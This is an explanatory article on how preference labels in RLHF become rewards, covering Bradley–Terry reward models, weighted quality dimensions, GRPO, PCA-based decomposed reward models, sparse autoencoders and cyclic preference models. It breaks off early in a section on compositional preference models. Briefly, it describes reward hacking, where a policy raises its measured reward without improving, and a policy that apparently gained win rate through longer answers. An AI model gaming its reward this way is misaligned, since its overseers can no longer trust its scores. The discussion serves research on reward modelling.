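# Splitting one human preference label into rewards on several quality dimensions

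## How a preference label becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. Usually, a person reads two outputs a model wrote for the same prompt and chooses the better one. A second model learns from many thousands of these choices to score outputs, and the first model then learns to write outputs that score well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes RLHF as the predominant method for aligning large language models, which means getting them to behave as people want.

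A choice between two outputs carries very little information. The person choosing usually has reasons, and those reasons may conflict. For example, one output may be more accurate while the other is shorter and easier to follow. Accuracy, clarity and brevity are examples of quality dimensions, which are respects in which outputs can be better or worse. Researchers have proposed ways to turn the single choice into a separate reward for each dimension and to train on those rewards. The gains or losses this split could bring depend on how ordinary training uses the choice.

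### Comparing two outputs

Comparisons are popular because they are easy to make. Rawat points out that a person cannot put a meaningful number on a paragraph but can reliably tell which of two is better. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists pairwise comparison among the simplest and most common forms of human feedback. Comparisons can also be quick to collect, because ranking several outputs produces many pairs at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs.

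A preference label records which output a person judged better overall. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give a real example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A user asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so the user should check a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, presumably because it gave the correct name. The added caution may also have helped, and the extra length may have counted against it, but the label doesn't record how any of these qualities affected the choice.

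Labels are also noisy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that two reasonable people may disagree about a pair, and that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The judge can also be a language model, called a judge model. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used one to produce preference labels for DeepSeek-R1, a separate reasoning model. It judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and they kept 66,000 pairs with a clear enough winner.

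### From labels to a reward model

A reward model is a model trained on preference labels to score outputs. Engineers usually build one from a pretrained language model by removing its last layer and adding a small one that produces a single number. The labels themselves contain no numbers, so training needs an assumption that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two outputs $A$ and $B$ with rewards $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$, it sets

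$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

This formula has two common derivations. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which shares its title with the survey by Liu and colleagues, assumes that each item has a positive strength $p$ and that item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ turns that fraction into the logistic function above. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a person perceives the reward of each output plus some random error, and picks the output with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve,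 this gives the same formula.

Both derivations treat disagreement as noise around one shared reward, which is a strong assumption when the labels come from people who want different things. Rawat argues that a reward model fitted to pooled labels does not recover a neutral "human preference". The fitted score reflects an unstated rule for combining people's preferences, which is determined by how people are sampled and which loss is chosen.

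Training then looks for the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. For a pair in which the person preferred $y^{+}$ and rejected $y^{-}$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big),$$

averaged over all pairs. Each label pushes the two rewards apart, in the direction of the person's choice, with a force equal to the probability that the reward model gave to the opposite choice. If the model gave the preferred output a probability of only 0.12, the push is 0.88. If it gave 0.60, the push is 0.40. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

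Minimizing the loss turns yes-or-no choices into a numerical difference in reward. Suppose 100 people compare the same two outputs and 60 choose the first. The average loss is lowest when the rewards differ by log(60/40), or about 0.41. A pair seldom gets that many labels, so the reward model has to estimate the difference from other pairs with similar features. To test how well this works, the InstructGPT team trained reward models on labels from four-fifths of the labelers at a time. The models predicted those labelers' choices with 72% accuracy and the remaining fifth's with 70%, which is close to the rate at which labelers agreed with each other.

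The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing, and the constant can vary from prompt to prompt. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a paper on a dataset for training reward models, points out that an output with reward 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than one with reward 2 on another.

### Scores, weights and labels

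A split reward involves three quantities that are easy to confuse. A dimension score is a number for how good one output is on one quality dimension. A dimension weight is how much that score counts towards the overall reward, and it depends on who is judging. The preference label is a person's overall choice between two outputs.

The usual way to combine scores and weights is a weighted sum. With $K$ dimensions, scores $s_k$ and weights $w_k$, the overall reward is

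$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s_k(x,y).$$

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, call this kind of reduction to one number "scalarization" and describe it as common practice. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) states that the weights are typically nonnegative and add up to one. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) fixes the scoring functions and varies the weights, so one set of scores yields a different objective for each user.

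For example, two answers to the same question might be scored out of ten. Answer A is accurate but long and somewhat hard to follow, while Answer B is clear and short but contains mistakes.

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity | Overall, weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Overall, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 9 | 4 | 3 | 6.8 | 5.33 |
| Answer B | 5 | 8 | 9 | 6.4 | 7.33 |
| A minus B | +4 | −4 | −6 | +0.4 | −2 |

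A person who gives accuracy a weight of 0.6 and each of the other dimensions 0.2 has a reward difference of +0.4, so by the Bradley–Terry formula they prefer A with probability 0.60. With the same answers and scores, a person who weights the dimensions equally has a difference of −2 and prefers A with probability 0.12.

The label is also uncertain. Two people who both use the accuracy-heavy weights and judge independently would agree about this pair only 52% of the time.

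The weighted sum fits into the reward model. Liu and colleagues describe a reward that is linear in a set of features, which come from inside a language model and can number in the thousands. They fit it by logistic regression on the feature differences between the two outputs. If three named dimension scores replace those features, the differences are +4, −4 and −6, and the coefficients to be fitted are the dimension weights. Labels can therefore provide some information about the weights if the scores are already known.

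In *HelpSteer2*, annotators rated every answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the reward model learned to predict all five ratings. For training a policy, the team combined three of them as 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, and gave complexity and verbosity no weight. They chose these weights because they best separated the preferred from the rejected answers in a public benchmark of reward models. The weights add up to 1.9, but multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change how outputs are ranked. It does change the Bradley–Terry probabilities. Doubling the accuracy-heavy weights in the example would raise the chance of preferring A from 0.60 to 0.69.

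The spacing of the scores matters as much as the weights. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues that a reward model only needs to put outputs in the right order, and that the Bradley–Terry model is one of several ways to do this. Correct order may be enough when a single overall reward is used only to pick the best output, but dimension scores that will be added together also need the right spacing. If A's accuracy score were 6 instead of 9, A would still beat B on accuracy and still lose on clarity and brevity, but its overall reward under the accuracy-heavy weights would fall to 5.0, and B would win.

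### What reaches the policy

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs. The standard procedure does not train the policy on the binary label itself. InstructGPT used human rankings on 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, then trained the policy on a separate set of 31,000 prompts "without any human labels", using the reward model's output as the reward. During this training, the policy generated new outputs that no person had compared.

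If the policy produces answers A and B, and the reward model has learned the accuracy-heavy weights, training uses the values 6.8 and 6.4, whereas a label would have recorded only that A won. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) illustrates this loss of information in a different setting, where a computer can calculate the exact reward of each candidate solution. Two solutions whose rewards differ by 0.01 get the same binary label as two whose rewards differ by 10. Human judgments come with no exact reward, but a reward model fitted to many labels estimates the difference. Comparing several dimension scores with one binary label is therefore a misleading way to judge what a split adds, because without the split the policy would be learning from one real number.

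Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is an exception. It skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, making preferred outputs more likely and rejected ones less likely. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) points out that when the preferred output is worse on some dimension, this training pushes the policy to get worse on that dimension too. For example, a label in favour of answer A would teach the policy to write answers that are more accurate but also longer and less clear.

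### From rewards to advantages

A reward of 6.8 means little until one knows what else the policy might have written. Reinforcement learning therefore works with the advantage, which is how much better an output's reward is than some baseline. Older methods train an additional network to estimate the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) avoids this by sampling a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt and comparing them with one another. Guo and colleagues used groups of 16. If the rewards are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of output $i$ is

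$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose the policy writes answers A and B along with two others whose overall rewards are 7.8 and 5.0. The mean of the four rewards is 6.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.0. A gets an advantage of +0.30, B gets −0.10, and the other two get +1.29 and −1.49. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

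The full objective adds two safeguards. Let $\rho_i$ be the probability of output $i$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. GRPO maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The clipping removes the incentive to change an output's probability by more than a set proportion in one round. The last term penalises the policy $\pi$ for moving far from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. This penalty is included largely because a reward model is an approximation, and a policy that moves too far may produce outputs that raise the measured reward without being better, which is known as reward hacking.

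Subtracting the group mean also solves the problem that *HelpSteer2* raised. GRPO compares outputs only within a prompt, so any constant that the reward model adds to all of that prompt's outputs cancels out. Dividing by the standard deviation is more contentious. If a group contained only A and B, their advantages would be +1 and −1 however close their rewards were, which is no more informative than a label. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the quality of the estimate depends on group size, the variety of rewards and even the convention for computing the standard deviation.

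The division also changes which prompts count most. On a mathematics problem where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a single correct output out of 16 gets an advantage of 3.9, but if eight are correct, each gets 1.0. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as a bias towards prompts where nearly all outputs are right or nearly all are wrong. The variant Dr. GRPO removes the division, but it may learn less from hard problems that only one attempt solved.

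The simplest way to handle several dimensions is to take the weighted sum of their scores and compute a single advantage from it. Guo and colleagues did roughly this for DeepSeek-R1, adding a reward for correct answers and a reward for proper formatting with equal weight. An alternative is per-dimension normalisation, which rescales each dimension's scores within the group before adding them.

### Where the dimensions could come from

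In the A/B example, the three dimensions were given, but a real preference label doesn't specify any. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of training data for alignment, argues that reducing a label to a single reward hides trade-offs that depend on context and leaves the policy shortcuts to exploit. Researchers who want to recover the dimensions disagree about how to do it. Some would infer them statistically, as hidden factors that explain the patterns in a large set of labels. Others think developers should name the dimensions first, score outputs on each, and use the labels only to set the weights. Some would have a language model write out the likely reasons behind each label and turn those reasons into a rubric, a written list of criteria for judging outputs. Others would rather ask people to judge each dimension directly, which costs more but involves less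 guesswork about what they meant. Another view is that separate dimensions are unnecessary because one overall score, learned from enough good labels, is sufficient.

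## The view that statistics can find the dimensions in the labels

Preference labels are plentiful, while ratings of separate qualities are expensive. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) could draw on a public collection of 550,000 labelled pairs, whereas annotators for *HelpSteer2* had to give every answer five ratings. A GPT model could rate answers more cheaply, but Luo and colleagues warn that this can introduce biases. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) also object to the cost, and add that rating several qualities makes annotators' judgments more variable.

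A list of dimensions written in advance can also miss relevant qualities. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) note that human feedback has many quirks researchers may not expect, so they want a method that finds the relevant qualities in the data.

Supporters of this view think that trained language models already contain the information needed to separate the quality dimensions. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called internal features, and texts that differ in tone, safety or correctness tend to produce different numbers. Statistics might then recover the dimensions from how these features vary across many comparisons.

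### Decomposed Reward Models

The Decomposed Reward Model (DRM) of Luo and colleagues directly implements this idea. A reward head is the list of coefficients that a reward model's last layer applies to the features. An ordinary reward model has one head, but a DRM can have as many heads as there are features, up to 2,048 for the small open model Gemma-2B and 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Building a DRM requires no further training of the underlying model. For each labelled pair, Luo and colleagues run both answers through the model and subtract the rejected answer's features from the chosen answer's:

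$$z = \phi(x, y^{+}) - \phi(x, y^{-}).$$

They then apply principal component analysis (PCA) to all these differences. PCA finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Each direction $u_k$ becomes a head, which gives an output the dimension score $s_k(x,y) = u_k^{\top}\phi(x,y)$. PCA does not determine the sign of each direction, so $u_k$ and $-u_k$ are both candidates, and if one rewards formality, the other penalises it.

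The dimension weights come from a few labelled pairs that show what a particular user wants. For each head, Luo and colleagues compute the average Bradley–Terry loss $L_k$ on those pairs and set

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-L_k}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}}, \qquad L_k = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma(u_k^{\top} z_i).$$

This formula is a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one. A head that gives both answers the same score has a loss of 0.69. If three heads have losses of 0.2, 0.69 and 1.5, their weights are about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.14. The formula therefore favours good heads only mildly, since a head that scores both answers the same still gets about 60% of the weight of a very good one.

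Luo and colleagues tested DRMs on Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), a benchmark in which the better answer depends on which quality the user asks for. They used five categories: user-friendliness, storytelling, linguistic creativity, scientific rigor and humor. The table gives the share of pairs for which each method picked the better answer. The random heads have arbitrary coefficients and are weighted by the same softmax formula.

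| Source of the features | One trained head | Random heads, fitted weights | DRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B reward model | 0.714 | 0.848 | 0.900 |
| Llama-3-8B reward model | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.931 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 0.746 | 0.630 | 0.796 |

Luo and colleagues tried two kinds of random head on the two reward models, and the table shows the better one. They report only one kind for the instruction-tuned model, which is a chat model. Their text gives the DRM's gain over the single head on that model as 26%, but the gain is 6.7%. The 26% figure matches the gain over the random heads.

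The comparison with the single head is also uneven. For each category, the DRM and the random heads had weights fitted to five labelled pairs from that category, whereas the single head had none. With Gemma-2B, random heads achieved 72% of the DRM's improvement over the single head, so most of that gain came from having many heads and a few relevant examples. In the fairer comparison, between the DRM and the random heads, PCA added 0.052 with Gemma-2B and 0.056 with Llama-3-8B, which is a real but much smaller benefit.

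Some heads did well on particular qualities. With Gemma-2B, head 9 scored 0.964 on humor, compared with 0.690 for the single trained head, and head 12 scored 0.825 on storytelling, versus 0.662. These are the best results among 100 heads on categories that may have fewer than 100 pairs, so luck inflates them somewhat. Among 100 heads with random outputs, the best would typically score about 0.64 on 80 pairs. Luck could therefore account for some of the smaller improvements, but not for the 0.964 on humor.

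It is less clear that each head measures one quality. Head 9 also tied for best on user-friendliness, and head 12 was the best on linguistic creativity. Luo and colleagues did not check what every head measured, and they leave open whether the last hundred capture anything but noise. PCA also requires the directions to be at right angles, although other sets of axes could produce the same overall rewards.

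### What happens when a label is reversed

If PCA finds preferences in the labels, changing the labels should change what it finds. Suppose there are only two features, accuracy and brevity, and two labelled pairs. In the first pair, the chosen answer is more accurate by 2 and briefer by 1. In the second, it is more accurate by 1 but less brief by 1. The differences are $z_1 = (2, 1)$ and $z_2 = (1, -1)$. Luo and colleagues' derivation uses the average of the products $zz^{\top}$, known as the second-moment matrix:

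$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\begin{pmatrix}4 & 2\\ 2 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix}2.5 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the second person had chosen the other answer. The second difference becomes $(-1, 1)$, but its product with itself is unchanged because the two sign changes cancel. The matrix and its principal components therefore stay the same. This holds for any number of pairs, so PCA without centring finds the same directions no matter which answer each person chose.

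The directions therefore describe how the answers in a dataset differ from one another. If half the pairs contain a long answer and a short one, length will probably be among the top components, even if nobody cares about it.

Luo and colleagues do offer a mathematical argument for linking PCA to preferences. They start from the usual objective for a single head $u$, with a penalty on large coefficients:

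$$J(u) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(u^{\top}z)\big] - \lambda\lVert u\rVert^2, \qquad \nabla J(u) = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\sigma(u^{\top}z))\,z\big] - 2\lambda u.$$

When $u^{\top}z$ is small, $1-\sigma(u^{\top}z)$ is close to $\tfrac12 + c\,u^{\top}z$ for some constant $c$. The derivation also assumes that the differences average to zero, which removes the $\tfrac12$. Setting the gradient to zero then gives $c\,\Sigma u = 2\lambda u$, where $\Sigma$ is the second-moment matrix. This looks like the equation that defines a principal component.

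Luo and colleagues leave $c$ unspecified, but it is $-\tfrac14$, because $1-\sigma$ falls as its argument rises. The equation becomes $-\tfrac14\Sigma u = 2\lambda u$. Since $\Sigma$ has no negative eigenvalues and $\lambda$ is positive, the only solution is $u = 0$. If we instead fix the length of $u$ at 1, as they do elsewhere in the argument, the approximate objective is $-\log 2 - \tfrac18 u^{\top}\Sigma u$, which is highest along the direction in which the data vary least. With centred data, the approximation therefore favours the bottom component over the top one.

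This makes sense, because the label information lies in the average difference between chosen and rejected answers. Once centring removes that difference, no direction agrees with people's choices on average, and the safest head barely distinguishes between answers. Luo and colleagues say that the link between PCA and preference learning is approximate, not an equivalence. Still, the derivation gives no reason to expect the top components to be the ones people care about.

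### How labels can still matter

Label information can enter a DRM in other ways. If the mean difference $m = \mathbb{E}[z]$ is kept, the same approximation gives

$$u = 2(\Sigma + 8\lambda I)^{-1} m.$$

This head depends on the labels through $m$, and it gives less weight to directions with a lot of variation. In the example, $m$ is $(1.5, 0)$ with the original labels and $(0.5, 1)$ after the reversal, so the head changes too.

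The mean can also affect the components, because standard PCA subtracts it from the data first and so works with $\Sigma - mm^{\top}$ instead of $\Sigma$. With this subtraction, reversing the second label in the two-pair example moves the main direction from $(1, 2)$ to $(1, 0)$. In a large dataset, answers usually differ in many ways that have little to do with which one won, so the mean is small compared with the overall variation and subtracting it changes little.

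The model that supplies the features is probably a more important source of label information. Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B were reward models in these experiments, so earlier training on preference labels had shaped their features. Good and bad answers may therefore differ most along the direction of the reward the model had already learned. This would explain why the first component, without any fitted weights, scored 0.735 on RPR with Gemma-2B, slightly above the trained head's 0.714. A survey, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), interprets the first head as the majority preference. That may be true of a reward model's features, but PCA alone can't establish it, because the uncentred components would be the same if the majority had the opposite tastes.

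The results for the instruction-tuned model fit this explanation. Although it is the largest of the three, its DRM scored only 0.796, and Luo and colleagues conclude that reward models are the better source of features. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive. Shuffling the labels before running PCA and checking whether the scores fall would test the explanation directly, but the paper's main experiments don't include this test.

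The few labelled pairs used to set the weights also provide information, including which sign of each component to favour. If $u_k$ and $-u_k$ are both among the heads, the ratio of their weights is $e$ raised to the average of $u_k^{\top}z$ on those pairs. A DRM may therefore work well in practice because PCA provides varied directions and the labelled pairs are then used to select among them.

### Sparse autoencoders

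Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences that a dataset can measure, which depend on how the paired answers differ, from the preferences that people express. If both answers in every pair are equally formal, for example, no number of labels can show whether people like formality. Their method, What's In My Human Feedback (WIMHF), therefore finds the differences before it uses the labels.

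The main tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rewrites a list of numbers as a combination of a few active features from a larger set. It is based on the assumption that two answers usually differ in just a few noticeable ways, whereas PCA describes each pair using every component. Movva and colleagues convert each answer into a list of numbers with an OpenAI embedding model, subtract one list from the other, and train the autoencoder to reconstruct the difference. Their autoencoder has 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair.

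A language model then looks at five pairs that strongly activate a feature and describes what distinguishes the answers. To check the description, a second model uses it to judge 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if those judgments correlate with its activations. A logistic regression then estimates how much each feature affects the chance of winning, controlling for the difference in length. Only this last step uses the labels, so reversing them would change the estimated preferences but not the features.

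Across seven datasets, these features achieved on average 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. Movva and colleagues also compared the active features with 5,000 explanations that some annotators had written for their choices. About 60% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. This is better evidence than accuracy alone that the features correspond to people's reasons, although a language model judged the matches.

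On LMArena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of those refusals were appropriate responses to toxic requests. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on the safety part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and its performance on other parts did not measurably fall.

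But a feature that predicts choices isn't necessarily one people care about. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. Three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left-leaning, and the examples suggest they disliked the topic because it was irrelevant to the question. A policy trained on a "sustainability" dimension with a negative weight might avoid the subject even when a user asked about it. WIMHF also leaves out most questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so its results provide little evidence about whether the method could isolate accuracy.

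Zhang, Shi and colleagues put a sparse autoencoder inside the reward model. They train it on activations from halfway through a Llama-3 model, using 50 million passages of ordinary text. For the 8B model, the autoencoder has 65,536 sparse features, of which up to 192 are active at a time. They then freeze the autoencoder and add a single layer that gives each feature a weight, so the reward is again a weighted sum, but with thousands of terms. Training on about 80,000 preference labels sets these weights and also adjusts the part of the language model below the autoencoder.

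A language model describes the features afterwards. A feature that responds to harmful advice had a negative weight, and one that responds to calculations and programming had a positive weight. Increasing the weight of a safety feature raised the rewards of good answers to safety questions and left other rewards almost unchanged. The reward model, SARM, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2. Replacing the pretrained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size reduced the score to 68.4, so the features learned from ordinary text helped.

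The descriptions are less convincing than the scores. The feature labelled "ethical considerations" responds to a warning about sharing sensitive information, but also to the stock phrase "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A developer who increased this feature's weight to make a policy more ethical might also teach the policy to end every answer with an offer of help.

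### Preferences that form a cycle

DRMs and both sparse-autoencoder methods use a weighted sum, so for fixed weights they rank all outputs from best to worst. A group's majority preferences don't always form such a ranking. Suppose one person cares only about accuracy and ranks three answers A, B, C. A second cares only about clarity and ranks them B, C, A, and a third cares only about brevity and ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No single reward can match these majorities, because A would need a higher reward than B, B a higher one than C, and C a higher one than A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses a cycle with the same two-thirds majorities to show that pooled labels can rule out any single reward.

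The General Preference Model (GPM), which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose, can represent such cycles. It gives each output $k$ pairs of coordinates instead of one reward. Each pair forms a small plane, or subspace. If output $i$ has coordinates $(a_{il}, b_{il})$ in subspace $l$, the score for preferring $i$ to $j$ is

$$s(i \succ j) = \sum_{l=1}^{k} \lambda_l(x)\,\big(a_{il}\,b_{jl} - b_{il}\,a_{jl}\big).$$

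The logistic function turns this score into a probability. The score is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping the two outputs reverses its sign, so the two probabilities add up to one. With one subspace, $\lambda = 1$ and every $b$ equal to 1, the score reduces to $a_i - a_j$, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

Three answers placed on a circle at 0, 120 and 240 degrees form a cycle. In one subspace with $\lambda = 1$, the score for each answer over the next is the sine of the angle between them, which is 0.87. The first answer therefore has a 70% chance of beating the second, the second has the same chance of beating the third, and the third has the same chance of beating the first.

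The eigenvalues $\lambda_l(x)$ act as dimension weights. A small additional network computes them from the prompt, so one subspace might count more for a medical question and another for a poem. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model automatically finds subspaces for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and style. Their main experiments test how well the model predicts choices and trains policies, but not whether any subspace matches one of these qualities. Because the eigenvalues depend only on the prompt, they are the same for any two users who ask the same question.

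On datasets designed to contain cycles, GPM predicted 100% of choices correctly, compared with between 50% and 63% for a Bradley–Terry model. On the original RewardBench, a more ordinary test, GPM raised the average score from 74.9 to 82.3 with Gemma-2B, but only from 90.6 to 91.9 with Llama-3.1-8B. The results on the constructed datasets show that GPM can represent cycles, but not how common cycles are in real feedback.

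Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, object that GPM entangles cycles with ordinary ranking. Suppose a fourth answer is better than all three in the cycle. On the circle, an answer beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it, and three answers that form a cycle never fit within half a turn, so the fourth cannot beat them all wherever it is placed. A second subspace solves this case, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of subspaces, there is some cycle to which a clear winner cannot be added. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had proved that GPM can represent any finite set of preferences if the number of subspaces can grow with the number of answers, so the objection applies only to models of a fixed size, which are the ones people train.

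Huang and colleagues' solution is to add an ordinary reward to the score:

$$s(i \succ j) = r_i - r_j + \text{cyclic part}.$$

A good enough answer can then win through its reward alone. On RewardBench 2, this hybrid scored 57.6 with Gemma-2B, compared with 56.4 for the best GPM and 55.9 for the Bradley–Terry model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the hybrid scored 71.0 and the other two both scored 70.1. These gains are small. The separation is also incomplete. The theory requires the coordinates of the cyclic part to average zero, but in one trained model they averaged 0.13 and −0.51, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this part may still contain some ordinary ranking. Even a perfect separation would divide preferences into a ranking and a set of cycles, not into accuracy, clarity and brevity.

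### From predicting choices to training policies

Most of this evidence concerns predicting which answer people prefer, but a split reward is meant to train a policy. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues did train language models with GPM. Because a GPM does not assign a reward to individual outputs, they scored each output by its average result against other outputs for the same prompt. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also builds on GPM's subspaces.

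The results depended on whether win rates were corrected for answer length. After three rounds of training with the smaller preference model, the GPM-trained policy won 48.3% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, while a policy trained in the same way with a Bradley–Terry reward won 44.2%. The GPM policy's answers were about 20% longer. After the correction, its win rate was 37.7%, and the Bradley–Terry policy's was 42.2%. The more flexible preference model may have partly rewarded length.

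In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) object that Luo and colleagues measured how well the rewards from DRMs predicted choices but never trained a policy on them. A reward can be right about most pairs in a test set and still produce a bad policy, because training produces outputs unlike those in the test. Kalra and colleagues adapted the method to simulated control tasks, including highway driving, moving a robot arm to one of several goals and doing kitchen jobs. Each simulated user wanted one particular objective, and one dataset combined all users' labels.

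Their method, P3L, follows the DRM recipe of feature differences, PCA and softmax weights, and then trains a policy for each user. No pretrained language model is available for these tasks, so they first train a network to summarise each sequence of actions. One version learns without labels or user identities. The other uses the labels and the identity of the user who gave each one, and learns to give similar summaries to sequences preferred by the same user.

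In the kitchen tasks, the two versions were sometimes almost equally good at predicting choices but very different as sources of reward:

| Kitchen task | Anonymous: choices predicted | Anonymous: policy success | With identities: choices predicted | With identities: policy success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 objectives | 90% | 33% | 100% | 83% |
| 3 objectives | 83% | 24% | 84% | 80% |
| 4 objectives | 72% | 5% | 78% | 66% |

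With three objectives, the prediction rates differ by about one percentage point, while the success rates differ by more than 50 points. This gap strongly supports the objection that prediction is a poor substitute for training a policy. The result also fits the label-flip argument, since the version that did well used people's labels to shape its features before PCA.

The anonymous version did better on the robot-arm task, where its policies earned an average reward of 28.6, compared with 16.7 for a single reward model and 31.7 for the version with identities. It also adapted to users whose goal was missing from the training data, predicting 94% of their choices on that task. However, these are simulated robots with clear-cut goals, and a language model's users rarely want only one thing. The method also needed between 15 and 250 labelled comparisons from each new user, more than the five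 that Luo and colleagues used for each RPR category. Kalra and colleagues had to choose the number of components for each task by experiment, using between 2 and 10, so PCA did not determine how many objectives the crowd had.

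## The view that the dimensions should be named first and the labels should set their weights

People often know roughly which qualities matter before they see any labels. A developer building a medical chatbot knows without running PCA that its answers should be accurate, clear and safe. Supporters of this view would write these qualities down in advance and have a judge model score every output on each one.

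If the dimensions are named first, only their weights have to be learned from the labels. A single reward head on Gemma-2B has 2,048 coefficients, whereas a list of 14 named dimensions needs only 14 weights. Each weight also belongs to a named dimension, so a developer can check whether it makes sense.

### Conjoint analysis and robot learning

Market researchers have worked this way for decades. In conjoint analysis, they describe each product by a list of attributes, such as a car's price and fuel economy, collect buyers' overall judgments, and estimate how much each attribute contributed to those judgments. According to *A short history of conjoint analysis* from Quirk's, a market-research publisher, the marketing professor Paul Green realised just before 1970 that a 1964 article by Luce and Tukey could be applied to buyers' decisions. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Green (1986) traces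 the technique to mathematical psychology and dates his paper with Rao on its marketing uses to 1971.

Market researchers design the products in their surveys, so they can vary price independently of fuel economy. But AI developers usually have to take outputs as a model writes them, and the more accurate answers may also be the longer ones.

Roboticists later used the same idea to learn rewards. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) asked people to compare two trajectories, such as two ways of driving a car. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) gives the usual formula, $R(\xi) = w^{\top}\phi(\xi)$, where $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of trajectory $\xi$ and the person's choices determine the weights $w$. Each choice provides only one bit of information, as *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression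 for Reward Learning* (2020) points out. The 2017 system therefore picked the pairs whose answers would rule out the most candidate rewards. In simulated driving, it found the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions.

An engineer can write a formula for a car's speed or its distance from other cars, but not for the clarity of a paragraph. Language models made the approach practical for text, because they can score such qualities on request.

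### Compositional Preference Models

An early version for language models came from Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*. A Compositional Preference Model (CPM) starts with 13 dimensions that the researchers chose:

- helpfulness, relevance, factuality, specificity and sufficient detail
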